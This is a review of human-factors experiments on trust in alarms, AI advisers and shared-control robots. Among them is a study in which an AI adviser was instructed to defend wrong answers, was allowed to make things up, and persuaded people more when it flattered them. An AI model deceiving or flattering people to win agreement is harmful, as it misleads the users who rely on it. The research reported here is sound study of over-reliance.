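Whether an operator should answer an alarm depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed fault wastes. If a check takes one minute and a missed fault wastes five, answering all 116 low-threshold alarms takes 116 minutes and saves 90, so the operator would do better to ignore them. Answering the 24 or so high-threshold alarms takes 24 minutes and saves 70. But if a missed fault wastes an hour, the low-threshold alarm is better, with a net saving of about 16 hours against 13½. The two alarms save the same amount of time when a missed fault wastes about 23 minutes, because the low-threshold alarm catches four more faults but requires about 92 more checks.

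An operator who ignores an alarm may therefore be responding sensibly to how it is set. With both alarms in this example, it also makes sense to skip checks when the alarm is silent, even if each missed fault wastes an hour. With the high-threshold alarm, checking every silent interval would take more than 16 hours and save six.

### Simulated drone flights

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested Meyer's distinction in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. The participants steered a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on the system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. This roughly fits Meyer's argument, which implies that people who doubt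 alarms respond badly to them, while people who doubt the aid's silence keep checking the gauges and neglect their other tasks.

In a related experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) measured where 39 student pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to fly to a series of locations, report what they saw there, spot camouflaged targets on the way and notice ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. Some pilots had no aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one that the researchers rated 60% reliable. The imperfect aid made either three false alarms and one miss, or three misses and one false alarm.

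| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures caught in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but turned to them promptly when an alert sounded. Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms took almost as long to look as pilots with no aid. They also took about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group to respond after looking, probably because they were checking whether the alert was true.

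When the pilots were busy, those with either imperfect aid did much worse than those with no aid. In quiet periods, every group caught every failure, so a designer who tested the aids only under light workload would have missed the problem. Both aids were also less than roughly 70% reliable, the level below which an aid stops being useful according to Wickens and Dixon's pooled estimate. With about ten pilots in a group and ten failures for each pilot, the percentages are imprecise, and several differences in gaze were only marginally significant.

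Meyer's argument fits less well with the time pilots spent looking at the gauges. Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms looked at them about twice as long as pilots with a perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure in ten. Wickens and colleagues suspected that these pilots distrusted the aid in general, but they inferred this from gaze and did not measure trust.

### Whether false alarms also undermine silence

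Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with far more errors and a more sensitive measure of attention. In their report, which became a journal article in 2007, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball inside a box while watching a deliberately awkward gauge. They pressed a key if the gauge's reading left its permitted range. After practice, they did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault.

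The researchers assigned the students to four conditions:

- no aid;
- a perfect aid, which announced all 40 faults and nothing else;
- a false-alarm-prone aid, which announced all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials;
- a miss-prone aid, which announced only eight of the faults but never gave a false alarm.

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a fault, and 56% of its alarms were right. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm, and 56% of the trials in which it stayed silent were free of faults.

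Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid announced a fault, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). With the false-alarm-prone aid they took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid took on comparable trials.

The researchers measured accuracy with *d′*, a score for how well someone tells faults from normal operation. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. A score of zero means guessing. Students with no aid scored 3.03, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid scored significantly lower, at 2.04. Students with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not significantly lower than the score with no aid.

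The joystick task showed how far students relied on the aid's silence. In the seconds before any fault or alarm, tracking error averaged 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two conditions. The difference between the imperfect aids was not significant. But tracking was significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect aid, even though students had no need to watch the gauge while either aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both responses to alarms and reliance on silence, whereas misses mainly harm reliance on silence.

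Students with the false-alarm-prone aid may also have tracked poorly because they looked at the gauge early to get a head start. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they could expect to have to read the gauge very soon. The researchers considered this explanation and pointed out that these students were slower to decide once the alarm came, which is odd if they had prepared for it. They also suggested that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to think of the whole aid as error-prone. In Lee and See's terms, that would be trust with low specificity, but the experiment did not measure trust.

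Each of these aids made only one kind of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry would also appear with aids that made both. They showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits and asked whether each grid contained a 3, which stood for a threat in an inspection task such as luggage screening. In some blocks, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared two seconds before the grid. For two groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time and the green cues either 75% or 95%. For the other two groups, these rates were swapped.

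The researchers measured how readily people reported a threat, using the cutoff *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. A lower *c* means more readiness to report one. They then compared each student's cutoff with and without cues:

- compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after a red cue
- reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without cues

A score of zero means the cue made no difference. The accuracy of green cues had no significant effect on compliance, which is consistent with Meyer's argument. But the accuracy of red cues did affect reliance on green ones (*p* = 0.004). When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave no measurable weight to green cues, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time.

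The imbalance is hard to explain by false alarms being more noticeable, because both cues were visible and the students learned after every picture whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust in the system makes them wary of an all-clear.

This wariness led to disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it clearly lowered performance. In the last block, students in the groups with a 75% cue had an average *d′* of 1.46, barely above the 1.41 they had just achieved without cues. They would have scored 1.93 if they had followed the cues and ignored the pictures. Even in the groups with a 95% cue, students scored 2.39 when they could have scored 3.03.

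Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same one-way effect in response times, where the accuracy of red cues changed how people used green cues. They found no such effect in people's ratings of their confidence.

### Thresholds that did less harm

Lowering an alarm's threshold can improve performance even when it adds false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two alarm settings for student pilots who did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. Twelve pilots had an alarm that produced ten false alarms and ten misses among 80 aircraft. Another 12 had an alarm with a lower threshold, which produced 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots with more false alarms had a *d′*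 of 3.38 for detecting conflicts, compared with 1.89 for the others, and their tracking error was about 11% lower.

The predictive values may explain part of this. With a simple on-off alarm, lowering the threshold only slightly reduced the share of alarms that were correct, from 78% to 72%, but raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. However, Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. The low-threshold system was also slightly better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and the comparison was between two separate experiments. They warned against extending the result to rare dangers, where far fewer alarms would be correct.

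How much people lose by checking an alarm can matter more than the alarm's threshold. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes a mining game in which 60 students earned three minerals a second by following a moving drill with the mouse. An alarm sounded when a cart in a hidden window might be full, and responding to a full cart earned 100 minerals. The researchers tried four thresholds, at which the alarm sounded for between 3% and 15% of carts that weren't full. Students answered about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between thresholds.

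That was a good strategy because a two-second look at the cart cost six minerals, which made it worth taking even if only one alarm in ten was right. The students also kept looking at the cart when there was no alarm, equally often at every threshold. The game never pointed out the carts that the alarm had missed, so the students may not have known how far to rely on it when it was silent.

Recent driving experiments found less tolerance for false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed young drivers clips from dashboard cameras and played beeps to warn of hazards. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and the beeps warned of 80% of them. Drivers located hazards roughly 0.4 seconds faster when a beep came half a second early, and a beep still helped when it came a tenth of a second late.

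In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half the clips had no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps no longer made drivers significantly faster or more accurate at detecting real hazards, whether the system was right 80% or 50% of the time. False alarms are the most likely reason, but hazards were also less common, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying which side it was on. Drivers were right about 93% of the time, which left little room for a warning to improve accuracy.

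### Faults that are rarer than in the laboratory

Dixon's students met a fault about once a minute. In the cockpit experiments, a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and roughly half were on a collision course. Researchers need this many events to get usable data in a few hours, but frequent faults make an alarm more likely to be right and silence less likely to be. If only 2% of Dixon's trials had contained a fault, 2.5% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms would have been right, instead of 56%. The miss-prone aid's silence would have been right 98% of the time, also instead of 56%. For aids with these settings, the experiment probably understates how much people would ignore false alarms in real work and overstates how much they would need to check when the aid was silent.

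People who search for rare targets, such as tumours in mammograms, also tend to miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes earlier work by Kunar and colleagues, which found that computer-aided detection reduces this effect when it is accurate, but that people miss more cancers when it is inaccurate.

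Most participants in the alarm experiments were students who were new to the task and worked for points, course credit or a modest wage. Dixon's 80 trials lasted 40 minutes. Someone who works with an alarm for years may learn which warnings to take seriously, or may grow so tired of them that they stop listening. A short experiment can't show which happens, so researchers have to study air traffic and hospital alerts in use.

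### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how well people notice failures in a machine that works properly most of the time. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

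After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that the other tasks drew attention away from a machine whose behaviour no longer changed, and it is evidence against boredom as the main explanation.

Calling these people "complacent" implies that they should have looked more often. But someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and even a person who divides their attention well will miss some failures if they check a dependable machine only occasionally. To identify complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people look with how often they should, given the machine's record and how serious a miss would be. This defence of the participants is less convincing when the machine is consistently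 unreliable, since its failures give them good reason to keep looking.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

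The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 37.5% said they had noticed this. Requiring half the participants to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a common proposal for keeping people alert, didn't help. In the last block this group was right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

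These participants had no competing task, so divided attention can't explain their failure as it might in the flight simulation. The difficulty of the judgement may explain it, because a physician who hears a faint murmur and sees the AI call the heart normal can't easily tell which is wrong. However, reliability always fell in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. Tiredness or the mismatch may therefore have contributed to the result.

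The ratings may explain why so few participants overruled the AI. Their trust in it fell by about 0.4 standard deviations between the first block and the last. But among participants who diagnosed first, confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner, even though those diagnoses did not become less accurate. Lee and Moray's theory holds that people hand a decision to a machine when they trust it more than themselves. If so, these participants had growing reason to defer to the AI as it got worse.

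## Laboratory experiments on advice from machines

An alarm signals that something may be wrong, while an adviser recommends an answer and can argue for it. To benefit from advice, people need some idea of how good the adviser is, and researchers have tested whether they learn this from experience.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance. In the first three, psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They got about half right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered them again.

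The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. The first four conversations established its track record. It defended the right answer in all, half or none of them, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in two, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

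In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them switched answers if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The students had been unsure about these questions, so it was easy to change their minds.

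The third experiment, with 420 students, gave the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a static one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

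| Share of students who gave up their correct answer | Earlier advice always right | Earlier advice always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, they didn't distinguish between the two. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that they preferred the bad adviser. Track record mattered for hints as well as conversations, which suggests that students treated the adviser partly as they would any signal that had been right or wrong before.

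The 67% also reflects a drawback of learning, since these students had good reason to rely on the adviser and it misled them. The experiment tested whether people respond to a track record, not whether advice makes them more accurate. In the first experiment, where the adviser's last answer was right for about half the students, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

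Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than growing as the AI performs well. Good reasoning would produce some of this pattern. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an adviser is an expert who is right nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is guessing between two answers. An error is five times as likely from a guesser as from an expert, so they should be 64% sure that the adviser is an expert after one error, 26% after two, and about 1% after four. A correct answer is only 1.8 times as likely from an expert, so four in a row would raise their certainty from 90% to 99%.

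By this standard, the students in the first experiment reacted too little, since 61% of them still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. When a question has two answers, they could even have used an adviser that is always wrong by choosing the other answer. But the third experiment suggests that feedback can build reliance. Among students whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those given feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those given none, in groups of about 50.

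In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. True hints had no such advantage over false ones. The students seem to have judged each argument partly on its merits without drawing a conclusion about the adviser. In the second experiment, students judged that the always-right adviser was wrong less often than the other two, but they followed all three equally, so a questionnaire alone would have misrepresented how much they relied on each.

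Students who had conversations with the AI could also have been responding to its manner. Across the four experiments, an AI that flattered the other person early in a conversation had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Real assistants are rarely wrong every time, and their developers don't usually instruct them to mislead people. But people who use them often get no feedback on whether the advice was good. They tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and someone who takes its career advice may never learn how the alternative would have gone.

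### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, participants recruited online got advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant, who had to defend an answer chosen at random. Advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human.

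People were more likely to follow the AI's advice if it had a better track record, but track record had no significant effect for human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI than in people, but the AI may simply have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. When defending a correct answer, it made false statements in 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers. It was also more persuasive in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

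The researchers hadn't told people whether their adviser was human. Nearly everyone who had the AI recognised it, but people with a human adviser were evenly split on which they had, and what people believed made little difference to how far they were persuaded. That favours the quality of the arguments as an explanation, although people also rated the AI as more reliable.

### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

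Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents. Question writers designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI. In the bonus rounds, the human players on a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A team that always picked the better of its two AIs' answers would have scored only 78%. Teams missed help 3.9% of the time, staying wrong when an AI had the right answer, and over-relied 1.7% of the time, giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. The 3.9% figure is approximate, because the paper also reports that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would leave 5.6% missed.

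These errors are much rarer than in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, probably for several reasons. The quiz AIs were trying to answer correctly, while the advisers in the chat experiments argued for whatever answer they had been given. Players knew the subject matter, could talk to each other and could compare two AIs. Over many questions, they also saw which AIs did well. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

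The measure of over-reliance is also narrow, because it includes only cases in which a team was right at first and then followed a wrong answer from an AI. In about half of all cases, players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. They then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases. Adopting the AI's answer was still sensible, because a wrong bonus answer lost no points and a blank one could not win any.

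Although the averages were low, teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one. Confidence scores were little help in choosing between AIs, since decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time.

Delegation, where players let an AI answer without seeing its answer first, produced the opposite imbalance, with over-reliance the more common error. In the tossup rounds, anyone could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong interruption lost the team points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an AI that interrupted too rashly. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, and 18% came too early. The early ones came far too early, by about ten questions on average.

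The better time to mute an AI is much easier to identify afterwards, when all the questions and answers are known. A team that waits for a second mistake before muting the AI may be gathering evidence rather than trusting it too much.

### Following a robot that has been wrong

In a 2016 paper, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a room, in some cases badly, and then staged a fire. The robot directed people away from the marked emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. Alan Wagner, another of the researchers, suggested in a Georgia Tech Research Institute account (2016) that people think robots know more about the world than they really do.

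The researchers themselves suggested that participants may also have followed the robot out of politeness, because they thought the experiment required it, or because they knew the fire was fake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* They found that only errors during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot. Even then, when it pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by a couch, two squeezed past the couch, two stayed with the robot and two used the emergency exit, according to Gizmodo Australia.

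A team led from the University of California, Merced has since simulated such emergencies in virtual reality. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues explain that they did this because of the problems with staging life-or-death crises in the real world.

The team published its latest results in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, and the Korean journalist 홍 (2026) describes them in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. A robot guided about 300 students through a virtual copy of a real laboratory. It took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistakes. Then a simulated fire or shooting broke out. In the fire, students smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt heat from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it, and 59% followed it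 past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

Students followed a humanoid robot 69% of the time and a non-humanoid robot 49% of the time. Those who generally liked robots were more likely to follow. When the robot lost power, every student escaped or hid, which suggests that they took the danger seriously and could find safety by themselves. This doesn't rule out that they had followed the robot out of obedience to the experiment, because switching it off also removed the instruction to follow it.

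This seems to conflict with the finding that people rely less on an AI once they learn of its errors, since these students knew about both wrong turns. But they may have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a room and still know where a fire is. They also had seconds to decide, in a situation many had never faced. The researchers would need to compare this robot with one that had made no errors to show that the errors made no difference, and with a human guide who got lost in the same way to show that people overtrust robots in particular.

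A human form can also increase suspicion. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. The two results are compatible, since someone may become wary of a robot in conversation and still follow one out of a building during a fire.

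### Rejecting a better forecaster

People sometimes abandon advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do as students. People then chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

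This is disuse, and learning from the machine's errors doesn't justify it, because the same evidence showed that the human forecaster made bigger errors. People may expect a person, but not a machine, to improve with practice.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues found a faintly similar pattern. An AI that was right half the time persuaded 74% of people in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the share persuaded by equally accurate human advisers fell only from 50% to 45%. The AI's persuasiveness dropped more after errors, but it had started so high that people still followed the AI at least as often as the human advisers.

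Giving people a little control over an algorithm's forecasts can reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people adjust a model's forecasts. These people chose the model considerably more often and made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed mattered little, so people seem to have wanted some say in the outcome rather than full control. These results are good evidence that the division of control affects performance, because the model was equally accurate whether or not people could adjust it.

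### Explanations and second thoughts

An explanation could help people judge advice if bad advice came with visibly bad reasons. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

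Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations that AIs gave in a quiz tournament, and checked which ones predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a correct answer were another AI's ratings of whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used wording similar to the question's.

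Whether an explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was among the best predictors of both, and players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when it did. But the AIs wrote their own explanations, so the explanations with better evidence may also have come with easier questions. Explanations of a single answer are also short enough to read in full, unlike the long plans and action records that people have to review when they supervise an AI agent.

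Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked some people to decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a designer who went by user satisfaction would have chosen designs that reduced it less.

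The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues similarly found that such people were harder to persuade. The quiz teams also had to answer before they saw the AIs' suggestions, which may be another reason they so rarely gave up a correct answer. But answering first didn't help the physicians who listened to heart sounds in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, perhaps because a first opinion is of little use to someone who isn't confident in it.

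### An AI that switches between agreeing and complementing

The most accurate advice may not be the most useful if it makes people stop listening. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, start from evidence that people judge an AI largely by whether it agrees with them when they feel confident. In their model, people always keep their own answer when confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with probability

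*r* = 1 − *d*

where *d* is the share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with them. If the AI is right in a share *a* of the unsure cases and the person in a share *h*, the pair's accuracy in those cases is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

Suppose a person is right in 50% of the cases where they are unsure. One AI is right in 80% of those cases and contradicts the person in 10% of the cases where they are confident. With its advice, the person gets 77% of the unsure cases right. A second AI is right in 85% of the unsure cases but contradicts the person in 40% of the confident ones. With this AI, the person gets only 71% of the unsure cases right, because they ignore its advice more often.

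Amin and colleagues therefore trained two AIs. One imitates people's judgements where they tend to be confident, and the other is trained to be accurate where they tend to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

The researchers tested the system in simulation, without live users, on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated people's answers and confidence from earlier human data, and people's reliance with the formula.

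| Type of AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the simulated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single AI trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| System that switches between two AIs | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone were right 65.1% of the time. The switching system produced the most accurate human-AI pair, but it was also by far the most accurate AI, partly because the researchers had stopped training early to leave room for a human contribution. The pair would have done even better if the simulated person had always followed the system's advice. To isolate the benefit of switching, researchers would have to compare the system with an equally accurate single AI.

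The assumption that confident people never change their minds is also doubtful. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were on average 95% confident in a correct answer, yet 42% of those who discussed it with the AI abandoned it. A bare hint, which is closer to the advice in the simulation, changed the minds of 17%.

If advice can change a confident person's mind, an AI that imitates that person misses the chance to correct their mistakes. It may also make them harder to correct, as happened with the quiz teams that missed one AI's right answer because the other had agreed with their mistake.

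## Experiments on sharing control with robots

A robot that shares control with its operator can act against the operator's wishes, unlike a chatbot, whose advice people can ignore. Most experiments on this use small mobile robots like those that search damaged buildings. Operators still drive most such robots manually, which Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, attribute partly to distrust. They write that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, workers steered robots entirely by remote control even though the robots had some autonomous functions. This was disuse only if those functions would have worked in a wrecked reactor building, which is far from certain.

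A team can change the robot's level of autonomy during a mission. The experiments differ mainly in whether the operator, the robot or both may change it.

### A controller that can take over

Manolis Chiou's team (he is a different researcher from Erin Chiou, who wrote about responsivity) gave their robot two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad while watching video from the robot's camera. In autonomous mode, the operator clicks on a map and the robot plans a route to that point and drives there. The team then built a controller that can switch between the two modes in either direction. It works in four steps:

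1. A planning program calculates how fast the robot would be moving towards its destination if the map were complete and the sensors were perfect.
2. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error, *e*.
3. It smooths the error over time, so that a brief hesitation doesn't count for much: *E*(now) = *α* × *e* + (1 − *α*) × *E*(before), with *α* = 0.06.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot isn't reversing, the controller switches modes.

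If the robot has been moving perfectly and suddenly stops, the error jumps from zero to 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the controller uses. The first such reading raises the smoothed error by only 0.006. The smoothed error passes 0.07, the threshold in the team's original design, only after 20 such readings in a row.

The researchers chose these numbers by replaying recordings of operators who had switched modes by hand. They picked the values that best reproduced the operators' timing, with a penalty for switches that no operator had made. In a pilot test, the controller still switched so often that it got in the way. The final version therefore uses fuzzy logic, which can treat an error as partly "medium" and partly "large" instead of assigning it to a single category. It also does not switch modes while the robot is reversing, since the operator is probably backing out of a tight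 spot.

Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant should ask when it is unsure what the user wants, but this controller can't. It switches the control mode, plays an aircraft's engine-failure alarm and announces the new mode in a synthetic voice. Its design also assumes that the operator is willing to give up or accept control, and that whoever takes over can fix the problem.

### Results in simulation

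Sixteen people used the controller to drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. Twice on each trip, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner and impaired its autonomous driving. Twice, the operator also had to judge whether each of ten pairs of pictures showed the same object from different angles. The researchers told participants to prioritize these puzzles over driving. An ideal team would have the robot drive during the puzzles and the operator drive during the noise.

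| | Only the operator could switch | Only the robot could switch | Both could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the trip | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Time to solve a set of puzzles | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches per trip | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The differences in completion time were all statistically significant. Collisions and mistakes on the puzzles didn't differ significantly.

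On these figures, letting the robot as well as the operator switch modes saved 44 seconds, or 11%. But the operator-only results came from an experiment that the same participants had done seven months earlier, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016). There they drove the maze three times, once by joypad alone, once in autonomous mode and once with the freedom to switch, in an order that varied from person to person. The trip on which only the operator could switch was therefore their second on average, while the two trips with the new controller were their fourth and fifth, by which time they had also had more practice at the puzzles. Some of the 44 seconds probably came from learning, as the researchers acknowledge.

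The number of switches is another reason for caution. When both the operator and the controller could switch, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on an average trip, and for four of the 16 people it made none. One well-timed switch could still save a lot of time, because the robot may otherwise stand idle for half a minute while its operator is busy with puzzles. For those four people, the controller can't have saved time by switching, but it may have helped by reassuring them. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". Most participants said informally that they trusted the controller to take over, but the researchers gave them no trust questionnaire.

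The comparison between robot-only and shared switching is cleaner, because people did both in the same experiment and the researchers rotated the order. Letting the operator switch too saved 18 seconds but raised the workload score from 28.9 to 33.2, a borderline significant increase. People found it easiest when they couldn't switch, probably because they didn't have to think about when to do it.

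### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues then tried the controller on a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove the robot from another room along a corridor and through a series of search areas. In each area they had to find a victim and a hazard sign. The victims were soft toys, with a meerkat representing a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each area, the operator had to sketch on a floor plan what they had found and where the robot had been.

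Most of the difficulties came from the building. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser, and one office had weak WiFi, which delayed the video and the commands. The researchers added a box that wasn't on the map and made the entrance to one office very narrow. Every participant used all three arrangements, and the order rotated between participants so that learning couldn't favour one arrangement as it had in simulation.

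| | Joypad only | Only the operator could switch | Both could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the search | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per trip | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch modes were significantly faster than those who could only drive by joypad. When the robot could also switch modes, the average time was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either. Letting the robot take over no longer showed a benefit and, judging by the averages, may even have slowed operators down.

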